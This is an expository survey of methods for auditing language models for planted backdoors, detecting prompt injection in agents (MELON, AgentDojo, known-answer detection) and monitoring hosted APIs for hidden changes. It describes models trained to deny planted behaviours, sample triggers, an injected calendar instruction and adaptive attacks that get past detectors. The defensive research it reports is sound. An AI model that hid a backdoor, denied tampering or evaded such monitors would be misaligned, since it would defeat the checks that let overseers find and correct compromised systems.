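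Sheshadri and colleagues reported in March 2026 that, before they were trained not to admit their planted behaviour, AuditBench's conversation-trained models admitted it on about 9% of test prompts and its document-trained models on about 51%. After training with KTO, the rates fell to about 1% and 2%, though these figures are for the KTO models made before the data error was corrected.

A model's denial that it has a planted behaviour is weak evidence that it is clean. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a planted behaviour, and that clean models never falsely admit to one. If tampered models admit their behaviour 51% of the time, one denial lowers the probability to 5.2%. If they admit it 9% of the time, the probability falls only to 9.2%, and at 1% it barely changes. Asking repeatedly adds little if the attacker has trained the model to deny the behaviour however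 the question is worded.

An admission is stronger evidence only if a clean model wouldn't make the same one. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, tested this with five pairs of models, each containing one clean model and one with a planted behaviour. They gave each pair ten leading prompts, such as the opening of an answer that already conceded a bias. The clean models described the behaviour about as often as the altered ones, so these admissions were not evidence of tampering. Steering towards honesty caused a similar problem in AuditBench, where models often admitted to faults they didn't have.

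A model's admission deserves more weight if the question didn't suggest it, if a clean version of the model doesn't make the same admission, and if it names something specific. Even then, its main use is to tell the auditor what to test. If a model volunteers that it favours Russia, the auditor can ask matching policy questions about several countries and see whether the answers differ.

Testers with access to the weights may get better admissions. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, fine-tuned many copies of one model to have known behaviours, then trained a single small add-on that makes all the copies state what they learned. The add-on also worked on models that had been fine-tuned very differently, and achieved the best results so far on an existing auditing benchmark. It is specific to one original model, so a tester needs to know which model the suspect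 model came from.

### Feeding a model's answers back to it

*An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*, from August 2026, tests a simpler way to explore. The tester sends an ordinary prompt, such as a request for a joke, then sends the model's answer back as the next prompt, repeating this for up to ten steps. At each step, the model receives only the latest text.

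The researchers planted backdoors in six models with 3 billion to 15 billion weights. Prompts such as "show my login credentials" made these models output the name of a type of attack. The researchers then started loops from 20 ordinary prompts. For comparison, they also sent each prompt ten times unchanged.

| | Output-to-input loop | Same prompt repeated |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoored models flagged | 5 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
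| Starting prompts that exposed a backdoor | 23 of 120 | 1 of 120 |
| Clean models flagged | 1 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Starting prompts that raised a false alarm | 2 of 120 | 0 of 120 |

Repeating a prompt helps only if that prompt can set off the backdoor. A loop changes the input at every step, so it can reach text the tester would never have thought to send.

The loop also puts the model's own words where a user's message normally goes, which leads the model to write like a user. One chain began with the question "What is Python?" and settled into short offers of help. At the eighth step, the model wrote "i need the database credentials with full access", and this message triggered the backdoor when the tester sent it back.

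This worked partly because 80% of the training examples contained triggers, so the models had learned that users usually write them. The researchers warn that the method could be much less effective at realistic levels of poisoning. The method also requires a way to recognise bad output, and in this case the researchers knew which attack names to look for.

The keyword check caused both false alarms because surveillance came up in the clean Llama model's answers, once in a list of uses for image recognition and once in a science-fiction story. The only detection in the backdoored Llama was also for surveillance, in a chain that began with "What is AI?". That detection may have been the same kind of mistake, in which case the loop found four of the six backdoors.

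Stopping after four steps would have kept all five detections and removed both false alarms. But the researchers chose this cut-off after seeing the results, so it needs testing on new models.

### Checking a classifier's explanation

Some companies use language models as classifiers, for instance to label messages as safe or toxic, and ask for a short explanation with each label. In *When Explanations Betray Backdoors* (August 2026), Liu and Zou use these explanations to look for triggers. Their method checks one input at a time and needs only black-box access and some clean examples.

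The method measures how much of the explanation comes from the input. One score, G₁, is the share of the explanation's meaningful words that also appear in the input. Another, G₂, measures how closely the explanation matches the most similar clause of the input, with more weight on distinctive words. The suspicion score is

D = 1 − max(G₁, G₂)

Suppose a film review reads "The plot drags and the acting is wooden". If the model labels it negative and gives the explanation "wooden acting, plot drags", all four words come from the review and D is 0. If a trigger makes the model label it positive and give the explanation "uplifting, heartfelt story", none of the words come from the review and D is 1.

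Even normal explanations use some new words, so Liu and Zou used 256 clean examples to set a separate alarm threshold for each label the model can give. They aimed to flag no more than 5% of clean inputs.

The experiments covered two models with seven billion weights, five datasets and four types of trigger. Before the check, the triggers produced the attacker's label at least 98.7% of the time. In 37 of the 40 combinations, fewer than 2% of triggered inputs received that label and also passed the check. The false positive rate never exceeded 3.7%. The three exceptions all involved one model sorting news stories by topic, and in the worst of them half the attacks got past the check. For the other model, the rate stayed below 2% with the same stories and triggers.

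Checking whether the model's reasoning agreed with its own label worked far less well, missing more than 90% of attacks in 35 of the 40 combinations. A model can give a consistent argument for a wrong label, but in these tests the argument usually had little to do with the input.

The check depends on the attacker not having trained the model's explanations. Liu and Zou also trained backdoored models to give convincing explanations for the attacker's label on the news stories. Of these attacks, 69% to 92% passed the check, even with a threshold that flagged 10% of clean inputs. A more elaborate check, in which the model quotes its evidence and the quotes are classified separately, reduced the pass rate to 46% to 63%. Liu and Zou recommend using the results to choose inputs for human review, and they don't treat a passed check as proof of safety.

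### Checking the test models themselves

All these success rates depend on the altered models having the behaviours the researchers tried to plant. Kane and colleagues checked this for some of the AuditBench models while testing a new audit method, limited-parameter fine-tuning.

The tester briefly fine-tunes the suspect model on blatant examples of a feared behaviour, but lets only a small random share of the adjustable weights change. If the model already has the behaviour in a hidden form, this small change should be enough to bring it out. The tester measures this by dividing the behaviour score after limited fine-tuning by the score after full fine-tuning. One public Qwen model sometimes outputs false claims that it has run code. When 5% of the adjustable weights could change, the ratio for this behaviour was 0.64. It was 0 for angry outbursts and for recommending hard drugs, two behaviours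 that an extensive search of prompts had never found in the model.

Before trying the method on AuditBench, Kane and colleagues screened 13 of its smaller models, which Sheshadri and colleagues had built from Qwen3-14B with example conversations and KTO. They publicly set two criteria in advance. A model had to show its documented behaviour on more than half of the prompts designed to bring it out. The lower end of the 95% confidence interval for how much more often it did so than the original Qwen model also had to exceed 20 percentage points.

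Only seven of the 13 models passed. The planted behaviours in the six that failed were flattery, self-promotion, agreeing with mistaken users, favouring Russia, writing reward functions that an AI could cheat, and hiding messages about AI welfare.

Limited-parameter fine-tuning distinguished all seven remaining models from the original Qwen, even though the examples were only related to the planted behaviours. For the model that doubted AI regulation, the examples dismissed safety reviews and called for rapid deployment. But the researchers had chosen models with clear behaviours and did not establish how often the method misses a behaviour or raises a false alarm. The original Qwen had also not been through any AuditBench fine-tuning, so part of the difference might come from that training in general. The tester also has to guess the behaviour well enough to supply related examples.

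The screening affects how to interpret a miss. Suppose an auditor finds the planted behaviour in five of the 13 models, or 38%. If all five are among the seven that passed the screening, the auditor found 71% of the behaviours that were clearly there. Some of the misses may be due more to failed planting than to a poor audit.

A model that failed the screening could still have a planted behaviour. One that misbehaves on 40% of the relevant prompts would fail the first criterion but could still do plenty of harm. A model could also fail because the original Qwen behaves in much the same way. If the original already flatters people, an auditor that reports flattery has described the model correctly but hasn't found evidence of tampering.

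These results don't directly correct AuditBench's main success rates, which come from Llama models five times as large as the Qwen models. Sheshadri and colleagues found that all 56 Llama models showed their planted behaviour more strongly than the original Llama, although this is a less demanding standard than Kane and colleagues used. The auditor reliably found flattery and self-promotion in the Llama models through conversation alone, while the Qwen versions of both failed the screening. The same training data can evidently plant a behaviour more firmly in one model than in another.

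A reported miss is hard to interpret without knowing how often the target misbehaves on prompts designed to make it do so, and whether it misbehaved during the audit. If the behaviour appeared in the audit transcripts, the auditor failed to recognise it. If it appeared only on the designed prompts, the auditor asked the wrong questions. If it hardly appeared in either, the miss is weak evidence about the auditor's ability.

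## Running an input a second time to detect manipulated prompts

A prompt injection arrives during a task, so an audit beforehand can't find it the way it could find a lasting change to the system prompt. Before release, testers can only measure how easily injected instructions would redirect the system. After release, an operator can also test each incoming text to see whether it is redirecting the system.

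### Measuring vulnerability before release

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a set of simulated workplaces for measuring how well agents resist prompt injection. The agent has tools for jobs such as reading a calendar or sending money. User tasks are ordinary requests, such as paying a bill, and injection tasks are attackers' goals, such as sending money to the attacker's account. The benchmark pairs every user task with every injection task in the same environment.

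| Environment | User tasks | Injection tasks | Attack cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office workspace | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack (a messaging service) | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel agency | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Bank | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 97 | 27 | 629 |

Besides the attack success rate, the benchmark reports two measures of utility. Benign utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when there is no attack. Utility under attack is the share of attack cases in which it completes the user's task without harmful side effects. These measures matter because an agent that refused every request would have an attack success rate of zero.

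A program scores each case by checking the state of the environment, for instance whether the simulated bank has recorded a transfer. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because an injection that worked on the agent might also work on the judge.

An attack counts as successful only if the agent completes the whole goal. One travel attack required the agent to book the most expensive hotel in Paris and email the user's personal information to the attacker. With OpenAI's GPT-4o, the agent often did one but never both, so the attack never counted as successful, even though either action alone could harm the user.

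In the 2024 tests, more capable models tended to be easier to attack. Weaker models often failed to carry out the attacker's instructions even when they tried, so a low attack success rate can reflect a lack of ability. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) uses the same benchmark to compare 13 models from six providers.

### Changing part of an input

To test a live input, the tester changes or removes the part that the output should depend on and runs the model again. A photo's label should depend on what the photo shows, and an assistant's actions on what the user asked for. If the output stays the same, something else in the input is probably controlling it.

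In *STRIP*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019) used this idea to catch backdoor triggers in images. In one example, they trained a model that reads handwritten digits to answer 7 whenever a small square appeared in the corner. They then blended a picture of an 8 with pictures of other digits. The model's answer changed with the digit they blended in, except when the square was present, when it was always 7.

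STRIP measures this with entropy, which Microsoft's scanner also uses to find backdoors in language models. If the model assigns probabilities y₁ to y_M to the M possible labels, the entropy of its prediction is

H = −(y₁ log₂ y₁ + … + y_M log₂ y_M)

With base-2 logarithms, an even split between two labels has an entropy of 1. STRIP averages the entropy over all the blended copies and flags the original image if the average is too low.

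The defender can set the threshold using clean images alone. For one model that classified small photographs, the average entropy of clean images was 0.97, with a standard deviation of 0.30. If the entropies are normally distributed, 1% of them lie more than 2.33 standard deviations below the mean, so a false positive rate of 1% requires a threshold of about 0.97 − 2.33 × 0.30 = 0.27, close to the 0.28 that Gao and colleagues used. Every triggered image they tested had an entropy below 0.00000001.

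At that false positive rate, STRIP detected every triggered image in four of five tests and missed 1.85% in the fifth. Ten blended copies were enough for a model that recognised traffic signs. Processing them added about 6.1 milliseconds to a prediction that normally took 4.6, more than doubling the running time.

Gao and colleagues say their method appears ineffective against triggers that work only on certain kinds of picture, unless the defender already has some triggered examples.

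### Asking a question with a known answer

Known-answer detection uses a similar idea for text. The tester generates a random key, such as "q7Rm2xK", and puts an instruction to repeat the key and ignore what follows in front of the suspicious text. The model should output the key if the text is an ordinary email, but the key will probably be missing if the email contains instructions that take over the model.

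*Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2023) compares this method with other ways of detecting injected text. The experiments covered seven language tasks, such as summarising text and detecting spam. The table shows the range of error rates across these tasks for the strongest attack in the study.

| Method | Attacks missed | Clean inputs wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
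| Flag text that a language model finds hard to predict | 77% to 100% | 0% to 3% |
| Ask the model whether the text is safe to process | 0% | 15% to 93% |
| Check whether the application gave a valid kind of answer | 15% to 100% | 0% to 13% |
| Known-answer detection | 0% to 12% | 0% to 7% |

Asking the model directly caught every attack, but only because the model flagged so much text as suspicious. Checking whether the output is the expected kind of answer works for a spam filter, which should output only "spam" or "not spam", but it is harder to use for summaries because almost any text could be a valid one.

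Known-answer detection did much worse against some of the other attacks. In one case, where the application's job was to correct grammar, the check missed 86% of the manipulated inputs, and most of those did redirect the application. The check tests whether the injected text overrides the instruction to repeat the key, but an attacker only has to override the application's own instructions, which may be easier.

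Liu, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *DataSentinel*, tried to fix this by training a detector model to be unusually easy to hijack. The more readily the detector obeys injected instructions, the more likely it is to forget the key when it meets some. Training adjusts the detector to reduce

−(average key loss on contaminated text) + β × (average key loss on clean text)

The key loss is small when the detector gives the key a high probability. β sets the weight given to avoiding false alarms. The detector therefore learns to repeat the key after clean text and leave it out after injected instructions. Liu and colleagues also simulated an attacker who knew the detector, and updated the attacker and the detector in turn.

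They tested the resulting detector on 35,700 contaminated inputs. Its false positive rate was close to zero, and it missed at most 7% of the inputs in any of the main experiments.

DataSentinel was less effective when the attacker's task was the same as the application's. For example, an attacker might alter a spam message so that a spam filter labels it harmless. The message may contain no new instruction for the detector to follow. *How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM* (2025) concludes that known-answer detection also has a structural weakness that further training can't easily fix.

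### How MELON works

These checks look at a piece of text on its own, but an agent's next action also depends on the user's request and on what the agent has already done. *MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses this fact in a check that runs the agent's own model twice.

An agent works in steps. At each step, the model reads the user's request, its earlier actions and everything its tools have returned, then either answers or proposes more tool calls. MELON adds a check before the agent carries out those calls:

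1. **Original run.** The model proposes its next tool calls as usual.
2. **Masked run.** The same model receives everything the tools have returned so far, but not the user's request or its own earlier actions. In their place is a neutral request to summarise the material and follow any instructions in it.
3. **Cache.** MELON adds any tool calls from the masked run to a list, which it keeps for the rest of the task.
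4. **Comparison.** MELON compares each tool call from the original run with every call on the list. If any pair has a similarity above 0.8, it stops the agent. Otherwise the agent carries on.

For the comparison, MELON turns each call into a short description and uses another model to convert the description into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The similarity between a call c and a cached call h is

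sim(c, h) = φ(c) · φ(h) / (|φ(c)| |φ(h)|)

where φ(c) and φ(h) are the two vectors. Two vectors that point in the same direction have a similarity of 1. For instance, the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a similarity of (12 + 12)/(5 × 5) = 0.96.

An exact match would be too strict, because the same attack can produce slightly different calls in the two runs. MELON also leaves out details that matter less for security. For an email it compares only the recipients, and for a payment only the recipient and the amount.

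The reasoning behind the method concerns what the agent's next action depends on. Let U be the user's request, A the agent's earlier actions, O the tool outputs and c the next action. In normal use,

P(c | U, A, O) ≫ P(c | O)

In other words, the action is much more likely when the model knows what the user wants than when it sees only the tool outputs. If an injection has taken over the agent, Zhu and colleagues argue,

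P(c | U, A, O) ≈ P(c | O)

After a successful attack, the user's request barely helps predict the agent's next action once the tool outputs are known. The detector therefore runs the model again with the request masked. If the masked run produces the same tool call as the original run, the instruction for that call probably came from the tool outputs.

### An injected request in a calendar

Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise the appointments for 15 May. The assistant opens the calendar and finds three entries. An attacker has sent the user an invitation with an instruction in its description to email the whole calendar to an outside address.

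If the injection succeeds, the agent proposes an email to that address in the original run. The masked run contains the same calendar entries and the neutral request, so the agent probably proposes the same email there. Because the recipients match, MELON stops the agent before it sends anything.

| Situation | Original run | Masked run | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No injected request | Summarises the appointments | Summarises the calendar | The user gets the summary |
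| The assistant obeys the injected request | Proposes the email | Proposes the email | MELON stops the agent |
| The assistant ignores the injected request | Summarises the appointments | Proposes the email | The user gets the summary |

The last row shows why MELON compares the two runs instead of raising an alarm whenever the masked run proposes a tool call. Many injections fail, and stopping the task in those cases would mean the user would not get the summary the assistant was about to provide.

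The cache lets MELON match calls that the two runs propose at different steps. Suppose the user has asked about two calendars. After reading the first, the original run proposes opening the second, while the masked run already proposes sending the email. The calls don't match, so the agent continues. At the next step the original run proposes sending the email, and MELON finds the matching call in the cache even if the masked run now proposes something else.

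### Results on AgentDojo

Zhu and colleagues tested MELON with three models and four fixed attacks, each on all 629 AgentDojo cases. They also tested MELON-Aug, which repeats the user's request after each tool output to keep the agent's attention on it. In the table, the utility under attack and the attack success rate are averages over the four attacks.

| Model | Defence | Benign utility | Utility under attack | Attack success rate |
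|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | None | 80.41% | 69.08% | 16.06% |
| | MELON | 68.04% | 58.78% | 0.24% |
| | MELON-Aug | 76.29% | 68.72% | 0.32% |
| o3-mini | None | 57.73% | 46.50% | 15.78% |
| | MELON | 50.52% | 36.29% | 0.95% |
| | MELON-Aug | 55.67% | 37.28% | 0.56% |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion weights | None | 74.88% | 54.65% | 28.50% |
| | MELON | 63.92% | 46.30% | 1.27% |
| | MELON-Aug | 67.01% | 52.94% | 0.72% |

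On GPT-4o, MELON-Aug reduced the attack success rate to 0.32%, while utility under attack stayed at 68.72%, almost the same as with no defence. The other models lost more utility under attack, with a drop of about nine percentage points on o3-mini.

The averages understate the strongest attack because the other three rarely worked on GPT-4o, even without a defence. The strongest succeeded in 321 of the 629 cases with no defence, in 6 with MELON and in 8 with MELON-Aug. The difference between 6 and 8 could easily be chance, so repeating the user's request, as MELON-Aug does, mainly improves utility. Under this attack, GPT-4o safely completed 32.91% of user tasks with MELON and 52.46% with MELON-Aug.

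Repeating the request without MELON left an average attack success rate of 9.18% on GPT-4o, but utility under attack rose to 77.86%. Adding MELON stops most of the remaining attacks but lowers utility by about nine percentage points.

Zhu and colleagues also tested the parts of the design on GPT-4o using the strongest attack. Removing the cache raised the number of successful attacks from 6 to 11, and deleting the user's request instead of replacing it raised the number to 17. When they compared the model's whole response instead of just its tool calls, 109 attacks succeeded, because the two runs often described the same action in different words. The attack success rate was about 1% at any threshold from 0.5 to 0.9.

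One comparison excluded known-answer detection on the grounds that it identifies an injection only after the agent has acted. However, *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses* describes the check as a separate run on the suspicious text, so an operator could run it before the agent acts.

A very low attack success rate on AgentDojo may reflect weaknesses in the benchmark as much as the strength of the defence. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, used a language model to remove suspicious instructions from tool outputs. This simple filter reduced attack success on GPT-4o to zero, with a utility under attack of 69.15%. They concluded that AgentDojo and similar benchmarks had weak attacks, flawed measures of success and programming errors. They could not fully reproduce MELON's results, so their comparison uses the published figures.

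### False alarms, missed attacks and cost

On AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks, MELON raised nine false alarms with GPT-4o, a false positive rate of 9.28%. With so few tasks, the true rate for similar tasks could plausibly be from about 5% to 17%. A small classifier trained to spot injections wrongly flagged 61.86% of the same tasks. Asking GPT-4o directly whether the tool outputs contained an injection produced no false alarms, but utility under attack fell to 20.83% because this check ended a task whenever it detected an injection, even if the agent would have ignored it.

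MELON's false alarms came from tasks in which the user had told the agent to follow instructions in a document. In one, the user asked the agent to pay a bill. The bill asked for a bank transfer and gave an amount and an account number, so both runs proposed the same payment. In another, the user asked the agent to do everything on a to-do list from a web page.

Zhu and colleagues argue that these are real security risks, since the agent would carry out unverified outside instructions. Their concern is reasonable for the to-do list, which anyone able to edit the page could change. But someone who asks an assistant to pay a bill expects it to use the details on the bill. MELON can detect that the document determined the action, but not whether the user wanted it to. *Influence Is Not Authority* (2026) describes the same problem in other guardrails that trace what caused an agent's action.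 *AttriGuard* (2026), a more recent defence, also tries to work out what caused each tool call.

If 10 of an agent's 10,000 daily tasks contained a successful injection, a false positive rate of 9.28% would produce about 927 false alarms a day and at most 10 correct alerts. The rate would be far lower for an assistant that only summarises documents, and perhaps higher for one that mostly pays bills.

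Zhu and colleagues examined 66 attacks that MELON missed across the three models. In 48 of them, the attack achieved its goal through what the assistant told the user, for example by persuading them to make an expensive purchase. MELON compares only tool calls, so it can't catch these. In ten others, the two runs made different calls because one of them already had some of the information it needed. In the remaining eight, the model made up information or a tool.

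The masked run roughly doubles the cost of using a commercial model. Response time increases less, because the two runs can take place at the same time.

An operator could pay for still more runs. Zhu and colleagues prove that using n different neutral requests and averaging the similarity scores reduces errors exponentially. If successful attacks have an expected score of μ and the threshold is θ, the probability of missing one is at most

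exp(−2n(μ − θ)²)

With μ = 0.7, θ = 0.5 and 100 masked runs, this is e⁻⁸, or about 0.03%. (The paper gives 0.018%, which appears to be a mistake.) But the formula assumes that the runs make independent errors. All 100 would use the same model and read the same tool outputs, so if one run failed to reveal an injection, the others might well fail too. The formula also assumes that attacks score above the threshold on average, which an attacker who knows about MELON has a strong incentive to prevent.

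### Attackers who know the defence

Debenedetti and colleagues warned in 2024 that it is extremely easy to build a defence that stops any one particular attack. They designed AgentDojo so researchers could add new attacks, including ones adapted to a specific defence. However, much of the published testing has used fixed attacks.

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, June 2026) reported that some defences, including MELON, had low attack success rates on fixed attacks but rates of up to 50% against adaptive attackers. The table shows the average attack success rates for two of the defences tested.

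| Defence | Qwen3-4B, fixed attacks | Qwen3-4B, adaptive attacks | Llama-3.1-8B, fixed attacks | Llama-3.1-8B, adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | 32.1% | 13.5% | 14.2% |
| DataSentinel | 23.4% | 27.9% | 11.9% | 16.7% |
| MELON | 3.86% | 20.8% | 4.52% | 14.6% |

On the Qwen model, MELON reduced the success of fixed attacks by about 88%, but reduced the success of adaptive attacks by only about 35%. On the Llama model, it gave no measurable protection against adaptive attacks. DataSentinel helped little even against fixed attacks, despite its low error rates in Liu and colleagues' tests. Those tests used seven simple language tasks, and the detector may not work well on the longer, more varied text that an agent's tools return.

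The fixed-attack figures come from 420 cases, but the adaptive figures come from only 40, because each adaptive attack takes many runs. He and colleagues chose the 40 from cases where the undefended model was already vulnerable, which would normally exaggerate the gap. This probably isn't the main explanation, though, because the undefended rates are almost the same for fixed and adaptive attacks.

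With 40 cases, a rate of 50% means 20 successful attacks, so the exact figure is uncertain. The models have only four billion and eight billion weights, and MELON may work better with a larger model that follows the neutral request more reliably. He and colleagues were also introducing a competing defence. Even so, near-zero rates on fixed attacks are a poor guide to how MELON would perform against a determined attacker. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, also found average success rates of about 92% for adaptive attacks on web-browsing agents, although they didn't test any defence that runs the input twice.

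A detector like MELON can still be worth using as one layer of protection. An attacker who copies a published injection without adapting it will get results closer to those measured for fixed attacks. An adaptive attacker learns from failed attempts, but each alarm gives the operator a chance to notice the attacker. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) notes that extra layers of detection take time but can catch attacks that the main detector misses.

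The other layers should have different weaknesses. One option is to let the agent choose the tools it needs before it reads any outside text, and block all the others. An assistant summarising a calendar doesn't need to send email, so the injected request in the example would fail even if MELON missed it. In Debenedetti and colleagues' tests, this reduced the attack success rate on GPT-4o to 7.5%. This defence can't help when the user's task and the attack need the same tools, as they did in 17% of the cases. Zhu and colleagues found that o3-mini blocked so many tools that it completed only about 4% of ordinary tasks.

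Blocking access to tools doesn't help with tasks such as paying a bill, because the agent needs to be able to send money whether or not the bill is genuine. MELON also tends to raise false alarms when the task is to pay a bill. Instead of ending the task after an alarm, an operator could pause it and ask the user to approve the flagged action. This would delay a user who wanted to pay the bill by a few seconds. If the user had only asked for a calendar summary, they would see a request to approve an email to a stranger.

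## Monitoring deployed models for unannounced changes

Many companies use a language model run by a provider instead of running their own. A company can audit the model before adopting it, but the provider, a rogue employee or an intruder could later alter the weights or the system prompt. To check for changes, the company can send the same requests at regular intervals and compare the responses with a baseline.

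### Why hidden changes affect unrelated inputs

A model uses the same weights for every request. Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts nearly all of them, so training on one subject also slightly shifts the model's token probabilities on others. This is probably why Petrowitsch and colleagues found that a model that mentioned whales only after a trigger gave "whale" a higher probability than before even on ordinary text. A system prompt has a more direct effect, because it is part of the input for every request.

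A monitor can detect tampering without knowing the trigger or the planted behaviour, as long as someone recorded the baseline responses before the tampering. If the model already had a backdoor when the company recorded them, later responses will match and the monitor will not raise an alarm. If the developer has published the weights, the company can run them itself to produce a baseline, but this helps only if the published weights are clean.

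### Comparing samples of text

Two services that run the same model usually give different answers to the same prompt, because each token is chosen partly at random. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) therefore compare samples of answers in *Model Equality Testing*. The samples can come from two services that claim to offer the same model, or from one service at two different times.

In their main experiments, the model continues 25 short extracts from Wikipedia in five languages, writing up to 50 tokens each time. The tester collects about ten continuations of each extract from each service, then counts how many positions hold the same token in two continuations of the same extract. If W₁ and W₂ are the average numbers of matches within each service's sample, and B is the average between the two samples, the distance between the services is

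W₁ + W₂ − 2B

apart from a scaling factor. If two continuations from the same service match in 12 positions on average, and continuations from different services match in 9, the distance is 12 + 12 − 18 = 6. For two services that run the same model in the same way, it should be close to zero. The researchers found out how much it varies by chance by repeatedly comparing samples from a single model.

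The test had a median power of 77.4%, at a significance level of 5%, against services that stored the weights at lower precision or added a watermark, a statistical pattern that marks text as AI-generated. It also detected fine-tuning on computer code more than half the time after only 42 training steps, even though the test extracts came from Wikipedia.

In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested four Llama models offered by nine companies, 31 endpoints in all. Each audit cost less than a dollar. They found that 11 endpoints differed from the weights Meta had published, some by more than an entirely different model would have. Only two of the companies had disclosed making such changes.

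The test can also reveal differences that don't show up in accuracy scores. One company's version of a Llama model and a low-precision version each solved fewer than 10% of a set of programming problems, but the company's version wrote plausible but incorrect code, while the low-precision version wrote nonsense.

*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied the test to unofficial services that claim to offer well-known models. One service's versions of GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 gave answers that differed statistically from the official ones on two benchmarks. According to the paper, passing the test doesn't prove that a service is running the right model, because the test covers only the sampled answers.

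### Tracking log probabilities

Collecting enough text for these comparisons every hour is expensive. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) reduce the cost by sending only the letter "x" and asking for one token in reply, along with the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. Some services provide these for the top 5 to 20 tokens.

These numbers vary slightly even when nothing has changed, because the provider processes requests in batches and may use different hardware for each. The method therefore averages each token's log probability over several requests. If token i has an average of aᵢ before and bᵢ after, and n tokens appear in the responses, the test statistic is

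S = (|a₁ − b₁| + … + |aₙ − bₙ|) / n

When a token is missing from one response's list, the method gives it the lowest log probability on that list.

Suppose a tester sends three requests before a suspected change and three after, and the responses list two tokens.

| | Token A | Token B |
|---|---|---|
| Log probabilities before | −0.50, −0.51, −0.52 | −1.18, −1.20, −1.22 |
| Average before | −0.51 | −1.20 |
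| Log probabilities after | −0.60, −0.61, −0.62 | −0.98, −1.00, −1.02 |
| Average after | −0.61 | −1.00 |
| Absolute difference | 0.10 | 0.20 |

S is (0.10 + 0.20)/2 = 0.15. A permutation test measures how easily chance could produce a value this large. It pools the six responses and calculates S for every possible split into two groups of three. If nothing had changed, the labels "before" and "after" would be arbitrary, and the real split would be no more likely than any other to give a large S. Only 2 of the 20 splits, the real one and its mirror image, give an S of at least 0.15, so the p-value is 2/20, or 0.10. Three requests on each side are too few to reach 5% significance. With ten on each side there are 184,756 splits, so a program tries a random selection of them.

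Log probabilities provide far more information than the chosen tokens alone. In the example, token A remains the most likely, while token B's probability rises from about 30% to 37%. A tester who saw only the chosen tokens would need about 780 requests on each side for an 80% chance of detecting that rise at 5% significance.

### How small a change the method can detect

To measure sensitivity, Chauvin and colleagues built TinyChange, a benchmark that makes 58 altered versions of any model. Some versions are fine-tuned for 1 to 512 steps, with one conversation per step, using either LoRA or updates to all the weights. Others have some weights removed or random noise added to them. The researchers applied TinyChange to five models with 0.5 billion to 8 billion weights, producing 290 altered models.

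They compared their method with Model Equality Testing and with a test that compares accuracy before and after on each of 100 algebra questions from a standard benchmark. Every comparison used ten responses to each prompt on each side.

| Method | ROC AUC | 95% confidence interval | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log probability tracking | 0.915 | 0.864 to 0.958 | $0.14 |
| Algebra questions | 0.878 | 0.802 to 0.944 | $332 |
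| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 | 0.612 to 0.731 | $146 |

The small advantage over the algebra questions is uncertain because there were only five original models, but the difference in cost is very large. The costs assume GPT-4.1 prices and one response to each prompt every hour, so collecting the new responses for one comparison would take ten hours. Longer prompts improved the AUC by only about one percentage point.

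Log probability tracking could detect even a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. LoRA was much harder for every method to detect because it moves the weights much less. In the smallest model, one step of ordinary fine-tuning moved the weights about 3,000 times as far as one step of LoRA. It took 256 steps of LoRA to move them about as far as a single ordinary step.

This matters because LoRA can plant backdoors, as Petrowitsch and colleagues showed. But TinyChange contains no backdoors, and its fine-tuning was deliberately light. An attacker has to train a model until the trigger works reliably, which may take more steps and larger changes to the weights. A LoRA backdoor could therefore be easier to detect than these results suggest. TinyChange also doesn't cover direct edits to the weights like those of Zeng and colleagues.

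### Thirty-seven suspected changes

Chauvin and colleagues also monitored 189 real endpoints from ten providers, sending hourly requests for more than four months. Each hour, they calculated S by comparing the latest 24 responses with the 24 before them. They reported a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint.

This rule flagged 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, at seven of the ten providers. Over 42.8 endpoint-years of monitoring, that is about one per endpoint every 14 months. All but three were on models with published weights, which users might expect to be the most stable. None were on OpenAI's 19 endpoints.

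The rule was much less sensitive than the laboratory test. An S of 1.0 means that the probabilities of the listed tokens have typically risen or fallen by a factor of about 2.7. The change in the worked example had an S of 0.15 and would not have raised an alarm. The rule also compares one day with the next, so it could miss a change that a provider introduces gradually. Comparing each day with a fixed baseline would help detect gradual changes.

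Nobody knows how many of the 37 were real changes to a model, or how many changes the rule missed. In June and July 2025, the researchers asked some providers about earlier suspected changes, but none confirmed what had changed. xAI and Fireworks AI didn't reply. Lambda and Nebius AI said they couldn't share details, although Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. In one case, the tokens changed but their probabilities stayed the same. The researchers think the service had made a superficial change to how it converts tokens into text.

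### Monitoring without log probabilities

Many services don't return log probabilities. On OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, only 164 of the 710 endpoints that responded returned them. A follow-up study, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), describes a method that needs only the output tokens.

The method sets the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses tokens, to its minimum, so the model normally gives the same first token every time. But for some prompts, two tokens are almost exactly tied, and tiny rounding errors decide which one appears. Even a slight change to the weights can break the tie, so that only one of the tokens appears. To find these prompts, the researchers send many very short prompts three times each and keep any that produce more than one answer. They found at least one such prompt on 102 of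 131 endpoints.

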